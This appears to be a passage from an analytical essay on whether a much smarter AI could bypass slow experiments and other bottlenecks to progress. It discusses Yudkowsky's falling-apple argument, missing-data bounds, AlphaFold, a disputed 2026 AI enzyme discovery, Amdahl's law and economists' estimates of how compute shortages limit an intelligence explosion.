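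Hackenburg and colleagues have therefore weakened the reason behind Narayanan and Kapoor's persuasion prediction, though they haven't refuted the prediction as worded. If skilled people were close to the limit of persuasion in general, an AI shouldn't have beaten champion debaters merely by writing more. Narayanan and Kapoor would need to explain why the limit is closer when the request is harmful.

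The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Lasting influence would probably require an AI to keep talking to people who were willing to keep listening.

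### Opponents and problems

How much extra ability helps depends heavily on whether the task is a contest. In chess, a lead of less than three pawns wins nearly every game, because the winner only has to play better than the opponent. War and poker are also contests, and Kahneman and Klein class them as fields where good decisions reliably improve the chances of success even though the outcome is uncertain. A small advantage can decide such contests repeatedly. Treating a disease is different, because whether a drug works doesn't depend on how far ahead of other chemists its designer is.

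So someone can consistently expect an AI to be very dangerous in a conflict with people and also to take years to cure cancer. Success at chess or persuasion is better evidence for the first than for the second. In understanding nature, more intelligence is likely to help a lot if the data already contain an answer that people have missed, and little if small errors grow exponentially or the necessary data don't exist.

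Any single figure for the returns to intelligence would hide these differences. Suppose a system multiplies numbers a billion times faster than people, is 1.8 times as persuasive, and is equally good at forecasting. Its average advantage is about 333 million. With the geometric mean, which Chojecki uses, it is about 1,200. Neither average shows how well the system forecasts, and adding more kinds of arithmetic to the list would raise both without changing the system.

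For the invented medicine with its eight years of trials, we need a much more specific figure, namely how much more accurately a better mind could predict their results from existing laboratory findings. Games, elections and debates provide almost no evidence about this.

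## Whether reasoning can take the place of experiments

A better mind could predict the results of a drug trial from existing laboratory findings only if those findings contain enough information. People disagree about how often they do. Amodei lists the need for data as one of his five limits, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a good enough reasoner would need far less data than people do. The best-known version of their view is a claim about a falling apple.

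### An alien message and a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, and each change carries one bit. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which form a single picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. By then, one of the two leading theories is that the first picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the second picture fits that theory. The third picture shows how the objects accelerate, and by the fifth the physicists know what to expect.

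In the story, humanity stands for a fast, capable AI, and the slow aliens who send the pictures stand for us. Yudkowsky's moral was that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam "would invent General Relativity", Einstein's theory of gravity, "as a hypothesis". The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but the machine would be directly considering it "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He was therefore claiming that the machine would think of the theory, which is a much weaker claim than that it would prove it.

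Yudkowsky accepted that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. On average, each new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. This limit still allows a lot to be learned from a little data. Twenty bits can in principle pick out one possibility among a million, and an uncompressed webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels has more than seven million bits. But most of those bits may be unrelated to the question, and so of no use in answering it.

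The numbers for the apple show how serious this problem is. At 30 frames a second, three frames span two intervals, or a fifteenth of a second. An apple released at the first frame falls

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 9.8 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{15}\right)^2 \approx 0.022 \text{ m},$$

or about 2 cm. At the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by a fraction of roughly

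$$\frac{GM}{Rc^2} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10},$$

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. A correction of 7 parts in 10 billion shifts the apple by about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ m, around a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the shift is about 15 billionths of a pixel.

Even a perfect camera wouldn't solve the problem, because a very slightly heavier Earth would shift the apple by the same amount under Newton's theory. Three frames can't even show that the acceleration is constant, because any three heights fit some constant acceleration.

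Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence, shows what remains. Writing GR for general relativity and N for Newton's theory,

$$\frac{P(\text{GR} \mid \text{frames})}{P(\text{N} \mid \text{frames})} = \frac{P(\text{frames} \mid \text{GR})}{P(\text{frames} \mid \text{N})} \times \frac{P(\text{GR})}{P(\text{N})}.$$

The first fraction on the right is practically 1, because both theories predict the same frames. Watching the apple fall therefore doesn't change the odds, and only a prior preference can favour either theory. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner prefers simple laws. If the shortest statement of general relativity were 100 bits longer than that of Newton's theory (an invented figure), general relativity would start out about 10³⁰ times less likely.

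People disagree about whether general relativity or Newton's law of gravity is simpler. In the LessWrong discussion *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, one participant suggested that quantum field theory, the modern theory of particles, practically requires weak gravity to behave as Einstein described. Someone pointed out in reply that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write and is much easier to compute. Both could be right, because the length of a theory depends on what the reasoner already knows. Someone who already knows quantum field theory may need to add little to it to get much of general relativity, but no one could learn quantum field theory from three frames of an apple.

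The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to any preference for simpler hypotheses because they know of no serious reason to believe that such hypotheses are more likely to be true. This is a fair warning against treating simplicity as evidence. But a reasoner needs some such preference, because infinitely many theories fit any finite set of observations. Simple laws also have a very good record in physics, though a much worse one in biology.

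### What three frames leave out

titotal's *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, an essay from 2023, argues that Yudkowsky's passage is wrong or at least misleading. titotal took it to mean that three frames of an apple would make Newton's gravity a leading theory, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity reasonably likely. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker than this. titotal recognised that he might only have meant inventing the equations, but replied that a monkey with a typewriter could write them down too, and that what matters is whether the machine could use what it had learned.

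The stronger reading matters for the claim that a large intelligence gap could get past the bottlenecks on progress, because a machine that has general relativity only as one of an enormous number of possibilities can't rely on it to build anything.

titotal agreed that the first few pictures would teach a superintelligence a great deal. Two pictures of an apple that has turned slightly could reveal that solid objects exist in three dimensions, and a third could show that objects accelerate. After that, each picture adds less. The 21st frame of a fall contains almost nothing that the first 20 didn't.

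A video of two apples falling side by side would seem to count against Newton's claim that all masses attract each other, because the apples don't visibly move closer together. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, they attract each other with a force of about 3 trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes an apple about seven billion times as hard. In ten seconds, the attraction would move each apple about a nanometre. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.)

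To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the machine would have to assume that something extremely heavy lay outside the picture. titotal thought it would find other explanations simpler, such as the camera being on an accelerating spaceship. This example helps Yudkowsky, because Einstein began working toward general relativity with the idea that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. A good reasoner might well take that first step after watching things fall, but the later steps depended on facts about light that a falling apple doesn't reveal.

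titotal then admitted to a trick. Both of the pictures in the essay came from computer graphics, and the programs that made them included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that confidently deduced either theory from them would have been wrong about where the pictures came from.

The essay's best argument draws on an experiment from the 1790s, in which Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls. He used a 160 kg ball, a delicate hanging balance and an enclosure that kept out moving air. Some facts have no detectable effect on ordinary observations, so even a perfect reasoner can't learn them until somebody builds equipment to isolate them.

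However, a real AI would have Cavendish's result and the rest of the scientific record, and titotal accepted that it would be far less constrained than the machine in the example. Humanity in Yudkowsky's story also has more than pictures to work from. It eventually reads the aliens' physics papers, learns more from their experiments than they did, and tricks one of them into mixing vials that laboratories have prepared. Getting much more out of other people's experiments, as humanity does in the story, is more realistic than doing without experiments.

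### Einstein and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity as a historical example on If Anyone Builds It. They count eight years before the theory's first test on new data. That test came during the total eclipse of 29 May 1919, when teams organised by Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington photographed stars close to the Sun in the sky and found that the Sun bent the starlight by the amount the theory predicted. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, so the wait was about three and a half years. Eight years is correct only if the count starts in 1911, when he published an earlier prediction of half as much bending.

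Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wait didn't delay any real progress, because Einstein's theory already explained a known oddity in the orbit of Mercury. Scientists gave it less credit for this because the observations came before the theory. In their view, people insist on new observations to compensate for their tendency to fit theories to facts they already know, and sometimes to cheat, whereas a better reasoner could judge old evidence on its merits.

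They are right about Mercury, because general relativity gives the correct figure without any number that Einstein could have adjusted to fit. The 1911 prediction supports their case less well, since anyone who trusted his reasoning then would have been wrong by a factor of two. But it also shows what further thought can achieve, because Einstein corrected the error by improving the theory, without needing the eclipse.

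The theory drew on a long record of observations:

- *Planetary positions:* Tycho Brahe's measurements led to Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion and then to Newton's theory, which any replacement had to match almost everywhere.
- *Mercury's orbit:* In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier used observations going back to 1697 to show that the orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. He put the excess at 38 arcseconds a century, and the modern figure is 43. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.
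- *Falling bodies:* In 1889 Loránd Eötvös reported that gravity accelerates different materials equally, to within about one part in 20 million.
- *Light and electricity:* Experiments such as Michael Faraday's with magnets and Hippolyte Fizeau's with light in moving water helped lead to Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905, which general relativity extends.

Yudkowsky and Soares admire Einstein for working out so much from so little data. He needed only a few numbers, but other people had spent centuries finding out which numbers mattered and measuring them accurately.

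Some of that time was unavoidable with the instruments they had. The excess in Mercury's orbit builds up by 0.43 arcseconds a year. If astronomers can measure the direction of the orbit to within 10 arcseconds, they have to wait about 23 years before the excess is larger than their error. With an accuracy of 0.1 arcseconds, they need less than three months. So a brilliant astronomer in 1700 could have shortened the wait by inventing better instruments, but not by thinking harder about the existing tables.

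Mercury also shows that good reasoning can lead to the wrong answer. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier proposed that an undiscovered planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. He explained the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet near the Sun, but that planet turned out not to exist. On the evidence available in 1859, even an excellent reasoner might have thought another planet more likely than a new theory of gravity, and somebody had to look for the planet to find out.

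Yudkowsky and Soares add that there were quicker ways to test Einstein's theory than waiting for an eclipse. A civilisation with satellites could compare a clock in orbit with one on the ground and get an answer in less than a day. This is true, since the clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. But in 1915 nobody had rockets that could reach orbit or clocks accurate enough for the test. Waiting for the eclipse would have been quicker than inventing both, unless a much better mind could have invented them within four years.

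### When the data are missing

Dominitz and Manski describe a problem that doesn't go away when researchers collect more data of the same kind. Suppose researchers give a treatment to a random sample of patients. They never learn what happened to 20% of them, and the treatment succeeds for 60% of the rest. The overall success rate is

$$E[y] = E[y \mid \text{seen}]\,P(\text{seen}) + E[y \mid \text{unseen}]\,P(\text{unseen}),$$

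where *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The patients whom the researchers followed contribute 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the treatment failed for everyone else, the true rate is 48%, and if it worked for all of them, the true rate is 68%. The data are compatible with any figure in between.

The width of this range always equals the share of missing outcomes, so a trial with a million patients gives just as wide a range as one with a thousand if the same proportion drop out. The range can be much wider in polling. Dominitz and Manski note that fewer than 2% of people respond to many recent American election polls, so a pollster who assumes nothing about those who don't respond gets a range at least 98 points wide.

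Researchers usually narrow the range by making an assumption. If they assume that the missing patients were just like the rest, they get a single figure, 60%. If they assume only that the two groups' success rates differ by no more than 10 points, they get a range of 58% to 62%. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. No amount of thinking about the patients who stayed in the trial can show which assumption is correct.

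Better reasoning can still improve the decision. Suppose doctors know that an older treatment works for 55% of patients and that a new one's success rate is somewhere between 48% and 68%. Compared with the best choice, they could lose up to 7 percentage points by choosing the new treatment and up to 13 by keeping the old one. A doctor who wants to minimize the largest possible loss should therefore choose the new treatment, even though nobody knows whether it is better. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret.

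Dominitz and Manski so far see no sign that the dominant kind of AI will deal with missing data better than people do. Their argument is persuasive for a single dataset, but an AI might connect the trial to other records, such as later hospital visits by the patients who dropped out. That would narrow the range without a new trial, as long as someone had kept those records. The paper doesn't estimate how much this would help in general, which depends on what existing records contain.

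The same reasoning applies to the invented medicine with its eight years of trials. Before the first patient takes it, all the outcomes are missing, so the range runs from 0% to 100%. Every forecast assumes some connection between the new drug and other evidence, for example that the drug will affect a patient's liver as it affects liver cells in a dish. The hopeful forecaster expects a far better mind to find assumptions reliable enough to replace most of the trials. That may be possible for some drugs, especially those that closely resemble drugs people already take. For a drug that works in an entirely new way, even the best available assumptions might leave a wide range.

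### Why physics doesn't give biology for free

People sometimes argue that a powerful enough mind would not need experiments, because it could work out everything else from the known laws of physics. Physicists already know the laws that govern the atoms in a living body, and those laws are short enough to fit on a postcard.

The laws of physics describe how things change but don't specify the starting point. Nobody could deduce from them that dogs exist, or which version of a gene a particular patient carries. Much of biology consists of such accidents of history, and somebody has to observe them. A laboratory can now read the 3 billion or so letters of a human genome within days, and they fit in less than a gigabyte. It is much harder to measure how much of each protein is in each of the body's roughly 30 trillion cells.

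Even with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions, the calculation would be too large to do exactly. The amount of numbers in an exact quantum description generally doubles with each two-state particle added, so 300 particles need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A single small protein has more than a thousand atoms. A large quantum computer could avoid much of this growth, but somebody would still have to measure the starting conditions.

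Scientists therefore use approximations. A common one treats atoms roughly as balls joined by springs and calculates their motion about 2 femtoseconds (2 millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time. Simulating one millisecond of a protein's motion takes 500 billion steps, which is more than three years of computing at 5,000 steps a second. Each step depends on the one before, so extra processors can speed up the work within a step but can't run all the steps at once. Replacing an experiment with a simulation can therefore mean waiting for the computer instead of the experiment.

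A superintelligence could avoid simulating a patient atom by atom if it found higher-level patterns, just as an engineer can design a wing without tracking every molecule of air. No one yet knows how many measurements it would need to check those patterns.

### Protein structure as evidence for both sides

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape that largely determines what it can do. Biologists used to spend months or years finding a single shape, often by growing crystals of the protein and scattering X-rays off them. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI program from Google DeepMind, predicted many shapes about as accurately as these experiments. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) calls this the solution to the long-standing protein-folding problem. That slightly overstates the result, because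 AlphaFold predicts the final shape but doesn't explain how the chain folds into it.

People who think reasoning can replace experiments have good reason to cite AlphaFold. By 2022, DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have measured. The program made its predictions from patterns in existing data, without simulating every atom as the protein folded. No person had managed to turn those patterns into an equally accurate method.

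But those data came from experiments. AlphaFold learned from the genetic sequences of related proteins and from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured and collected in a public database since 1971. It then predicted 200 million structures, more than 1,000 for each measured one, which made each of those experiments far more valuable. A better mind might have needed only a fraction of the 170,000 structures, but AlphaFold's success doesn't show how small that fraction could be.

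Protein structure was also an unusually suitable problem because biologists had already recorded many thousands of structures in the same format. Nobody has a comparable collection of data on how different drugs affect human ageing, partly because each entry would take decades.

AI can also design new proteins, and better predictions reduce the need for testing but don't eliminate it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that designs by two of the company's models worked in more than 20% of laboratory tests across 15 target molecules. Success rates for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. If 20% of designs work and the results are independent, a laboratory that tests 11 designs has a better than 90% chance of finding at least one that works. If only 1% worked, it would need to test about 230 for the same chance. Better prediction therefore saves a great deal of material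 and effort. It may save much less time, because a laboratory can test many designs at once, and the last round of tests will still be necessary as long as some targets have a success rate of zero.

### The enzyme dispute of 2026

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI had found an enzyme system that biologists seemed to have overlooked in public data. The system, which Anthropic named ART, comes from viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of the gene for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats like those in CRISPR.

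The company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes the bottleneck in this kind of research as a shortage of attention. Genetic databases double every four years. Ordinary software finds only the features someone programmed it to find, and experts who might notice something odd can't read everything.

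*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents searched 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input and sent people 19 reports. One agent noticed repeats "by eye" while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, then counted them and searched the scientific literature before reporting them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the search for promising candidates would have taken an expert weeks or months.

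The information had been available for five years. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) explains that researchers published the genome of one of these viruses in September 2021. They identified the enzyme but didn't describe the repeats or the partner gene, and other laboratories studied related viruses over the next two years. The case shows that existing data can contain more than its readers have reported.

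The models could miss the repeats too. When Anthropic put the DNA directly into the prompt, its four most capable models found the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When it supplied the same DNA in files, with analysis tools, one model's success rate fell to 32%. In 39% of those attempts, the model never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat. Success depended on whether the model looked at the right data as well as on how well it could reason.

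Anthropic's scientists also got their next finding from old data. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that they went back to an experiment published in 2022, in which other researchers had recorded the RNA in infected bacteria without studying ART. They found in those records that the repeats produce many short RNA molecules, and confirmed it by putting the repeats into *E. coli*. Human scientists did all the laboratory work. At the time of the announcement, the team hadn't shown that the enzyme is active and didn't know what the system does.

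A few days later, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, asked whether Claude had made the discovery by its own reasoning or partly by drawing on his team's unpublished findings. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched it. Mestre said the team had studied these enzymes for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek*.

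Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on what users typed, and that its biologists had no access to such records. If this is right, Claude found the repeats independently. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they would need to inspect both the training data and the Copenhagen team's conversations. If the team's findings did reach the model, the discovery is much weaker evidence of what AI can work out from raw data.

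Mestre's account matters even if Anthropic is right, because it means at least one group of human experts was already studying the system. That same week, a team that included Stanford researchers also described similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes, using an AI model trained only on DNA. The comparison between Claude and people is therefore less one-sided than the announcement suggested. Comparing Claude's 21.5 hours with the Copenhagen team's four years would be equally misleading, since nobody outside the team knows how much of those four years went into finding the system and how much into studying what it does.

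Predicting the function of ART could be a better test of reasoning. If an AI did this from existing data and laboratory work confirmed the prediction, that would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view than the discovery of the repeats. The evidence would be stronger still if the AI published its prediction before anybody ran the experiment, because nobody could then dispute where the answer came from.

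## How far the slowest step holds back the whole

Better reasoning can replace some experiments, but hardly anyone expects it to replace all of them. The three positions also differ on how much a project speeds up when thinking becomes fast and plentiful but the other steps stay slow.

Computer engineers have a simple rule for this. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run side by side, so the remaining parts soon take up most of the time. If *p* is the share of the original time that somebody manages to speed up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

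$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+\frac{p}{s}}.$$

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks and nobody can shorten ten of them. An AI that does the other 90 weeks' work ten times faster finishes the project in 19 weeks, and one that does it 100 times faster finishes in just under 11. Even if the AI needed no time for its share, the project would still take ten weeks, so it can go at most ten times faster. The invented medicine, where trials take eight of the ten years, can be finished at most 1.25 times faster.

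Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but a faster worker can also take on more projects. The computer scientist John Gustafson observed in 1988 that people with faster machines usually tackle larger problems. Amodei uses this reasoning to reconcile a minimum time for each discovery with a century of medical progress in a decade. But each extra project needs its own equipment and materials, which may also run short.

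### When one input can partly replace another

Careful thinking can partly make up for a shortage of equipment. A chemist with one machine can get more out of it by planning each run well, though only up to a point. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the constant-elasticity formula:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

- *Y* is output, which in research means the pace of progress.
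- *L* is the amount of thinking.
- *K* is the other input, such as laboratory equipment or computing power.
- *α* is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much *K* matters compared with *L*.
- *ρ* sets how easily one input can stand in for the other.

Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. When ρ is above 0 (σ above 1), plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When ρ is below 0, it can't, and output has a ceiling however much thinking goes in. When ρ is 0, output has no ceiling but grows more slowly than thinking does.

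The table shows how much output rises if the two inputs have equal weights (α = 0.5) and the supply of *K* stays at 1.

| Thinking multiplied by | Output if ρ = 0 | Output if ρ = −0.2 | Output if ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling | None | 32 | 2 |

The figure of 2.8 comes from raising 10 to the power −0.2, which gives 0.63. The average of 0.63 and 1 is about 0.815, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −5, gives 2.8. As thinking grows without limit, its term approaches zero and the result approaches 0.5 to the power −5, which is 32. If ρ is −1, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 2. This last case is Amdahl's law for a project in which half of the time cannot be shortened.

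The first row shows why ρ is so hard to estimate. Doubling the amount of thinking raises output by 33% if the ceiling is 2 and by 40% if the ceiling is 32. A study of an industry in which the ratio of inputs only doubled could easily confuse the two ceilings.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop AI from speeding up AI research

People have argued most about the value of ρ for AI research, because a shortage of computing power could stop an intelligence explosion. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that show which ideas work. If AI systems took over the research while the number of chips stayed the same, extra thinking might soon have little effect.

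Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to a version of this objection from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch took a σ of 0.7, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing. Forethought calculates that, at this value, AI software could improve at most six times faster than it does today, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

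Forethought thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They come from studies in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply the amount of thinking by many thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, while AIs doing research would be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in a laboratory were as good as its best employee than if everyone were average. Their median answer was six times. This is only a guess, and it concerns differences within the human range, but factory data don't cover differences in ability at all.

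Forethought also argues that the scarce input is the number of experiments, and that better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. A sceptic can reply that the important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that these experiments grow to use up any savings. Forethought points out that the number of these experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed over that period, but it didn't.

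This is good evidence that researchers can learn a lot from smaller experiments, but it comes from a period when companies were also hiring many more researchers and training ever larger models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms for the first stage of training cut its computing needs 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the progress may therefore have depended on scaling up, which a company with a fixed number of chips couldn't keep doing.

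Forethought also argues that there are several routes to better AI, such as cleverer experimental design or better software around an existing model, and that it is enough for one of them to avoid the shortage of chips. That is true, but it doesn't establish how far any such route could go.

Forethought itself estimates that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, mainly because it judges a maximum speed-up of less than ten implausible and one of less than 30 somewhat implausible. It based that judgement on thinking about what abundant AI researchers could do and on conversations with people in the field, so it in effect guessed the ceiling and worked back to ρ. It gives a 10–40% chance that AI could raise *effective training compute* at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. This measure counts an improvement in algorithms as if it were extra chips.

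Forethought says values within its range make little difference in the early stages. But with a thousand times as much thinking, the speed-up already varies from 10-fold to 32-fold across that range.

### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the first estimate based on AI companies themselves. It uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and Whitfill and Wu looked at how strongly the companies reacted, because a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips when their relative price falls.

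The amount of computing per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% fall in its relative price, giving an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. On this estimate, computing power and thinking are good substitutes, so a fixed amount of computing power would not cap the progress that abundant thinking could produce.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. Computing became cheaper, but each of these experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than prices fell. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as we would expect if they couldn't do without them. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

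The two results conflict because they assume that different inputs are scarce. The first is closer to the truth if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the second if they can't.

Neither estimate is reliable. No company had published how much computing it used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third as much as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, so they couldn't observe how a company copes with more or fewer of them. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. According to a later figure from Epoch, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong would change the estimates only if the true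 ratio drifted over the decade.

The first estimate is sensitive to how one calculates the price of computing. In one check, a different method reduced σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the result qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 implies a ceiling, while the original estimate implied none. The new estimate's margin of error includes 1, so σ could still be on either side of it.

| Estimate | σ | ρ | Ceiling with equal weights |
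|---|---|---|---|
| American manufacturing, cited by Epoch | 0.7 | −0.4 | About 6 |
| Economists' wider range, cited by Forethought | 0.45 to 0.87 | −1.2 to −0.15 | About 2 to 100 |
| Forethought's guess for AI research | 0.83 to 1 | −0.2 to 0 | 32 to none |
| Whitfill and Wu, computing power | 2.58 | 0.61 | None |
| Whitfill and Wu, computing power at recalculated prices | 0.89 | −0.12 | About 300 |
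| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | About 0 | Far below 0 | 1, meaning no gain |

### A fixed list of steps

All these calculations assume a fixed list of steps. Extra thinking helps people or machines finish the steps sooner or manage with too little equipment, but α and ρ stay the same. The bypass claim is that a large enough gap in intelligence changes the list itself.

In the 100-week project, suppose the ten weeks that nobody could shorten were a single test, and an AI thinks of a different test that takes one week. The project can now go up to 100 times faster instead of ten. This is consistent with Amdahl's law, which gives the limit for a fixed list of steps, because the AI has changed the list. Both sides can therefore accept the law and still disagree about whether the slow tenth of the project is unavoidable. The law alone doesn't refute the bypass claim, and a high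 theoretical speed-up supports the claim only if someone can say which step disappears.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models an intermediate case, in which the list of research tasks stays fixed but the share that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. If those tasks took up a tenth of the original time, and nobody could speed them up, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 10 times. The limit would rise to 20 times if their share fell to a twentieth, and to 100 times if it fell to a hundredth. This is a plausible account of how people could stop being the bottleneck. The model leaves out shortages of computing power, so it can't predict whether chips would then become the bottleneck.

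Some evidence suggests that people change the list when one input becomes abundant. Long-run estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero than short-run ones, and Forethought cites a hypothesis from the economist Charles Jones to explain the difference. A firm that suddenly gets many more workers can't use them well with its existing machines, but over the years it invents methods that suit its new mix. Forethought suggests that fast AIs could reorganise AI research in this way within days or weeks.

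That seems possible for software, which an AI can rewrite immediately, but less so where new methods need new machines. The long-run estimates show only that people did it over a long time.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments to measure how far thinking can replace computing power. The most informative would have a company give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to use AI labour in the experiment. Another is to skip the experiment and ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

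These experiments would measure ρ for today's methods. To find out whether intelligence changes the list, a company would have to repeat them with better and better AI while keeping the chips the same. Suppose the first experiments had firmly established equal weights and a ρ of −1. Ten times as much thinking should then make research 1.8 times faster, and no amount of thinking should make it more than twice as fast. If research later became four times faster on the same chips, that would be strong evidence that the AI had got round the bottleneck. The company could learn how from records of which experiments its teams had stopped running.

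Nobody seems to have published such a series. But three fields already have abundant AI thinking, and they differ in what else they depend on. None of the AI systems studied in these fields far surpasses people in every domain, so the evidence can't directly test whether a large intelligence gap could get past the bottlenecks. It shows only how bottlenecks behave when the gap is small or uneven.

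### Mathematics

A mathematician needs no laboratory, so thinking makes up almost all of the work. We expect abundant thinking to help more in mathematics than in medicine, whichever of the three positions is right.

In the largest example, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model therefore produced about one publishable group of results for every 11 problems. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open problem in theoretical computer science.

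Checking the manuscripts has been much slower than producing them. OpenAI released versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. But a company representative acknowledged that about half of the results had been published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, and the collection was still open to independent checking in mid-October. The panel of mathematicians that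 OpenAI consulted hadn't endorsed the findings.

AI can speed up some of this checking too. In September, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find it and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. If the 17 hours were fixed, finding the solution instantly would make the whole job only about six times faster. But writing a proof in Lean is also a thinking task, so a better AI could shorten it as well. Where a computer can do checks that human referees used to do, computer checking has already replaced a human step.

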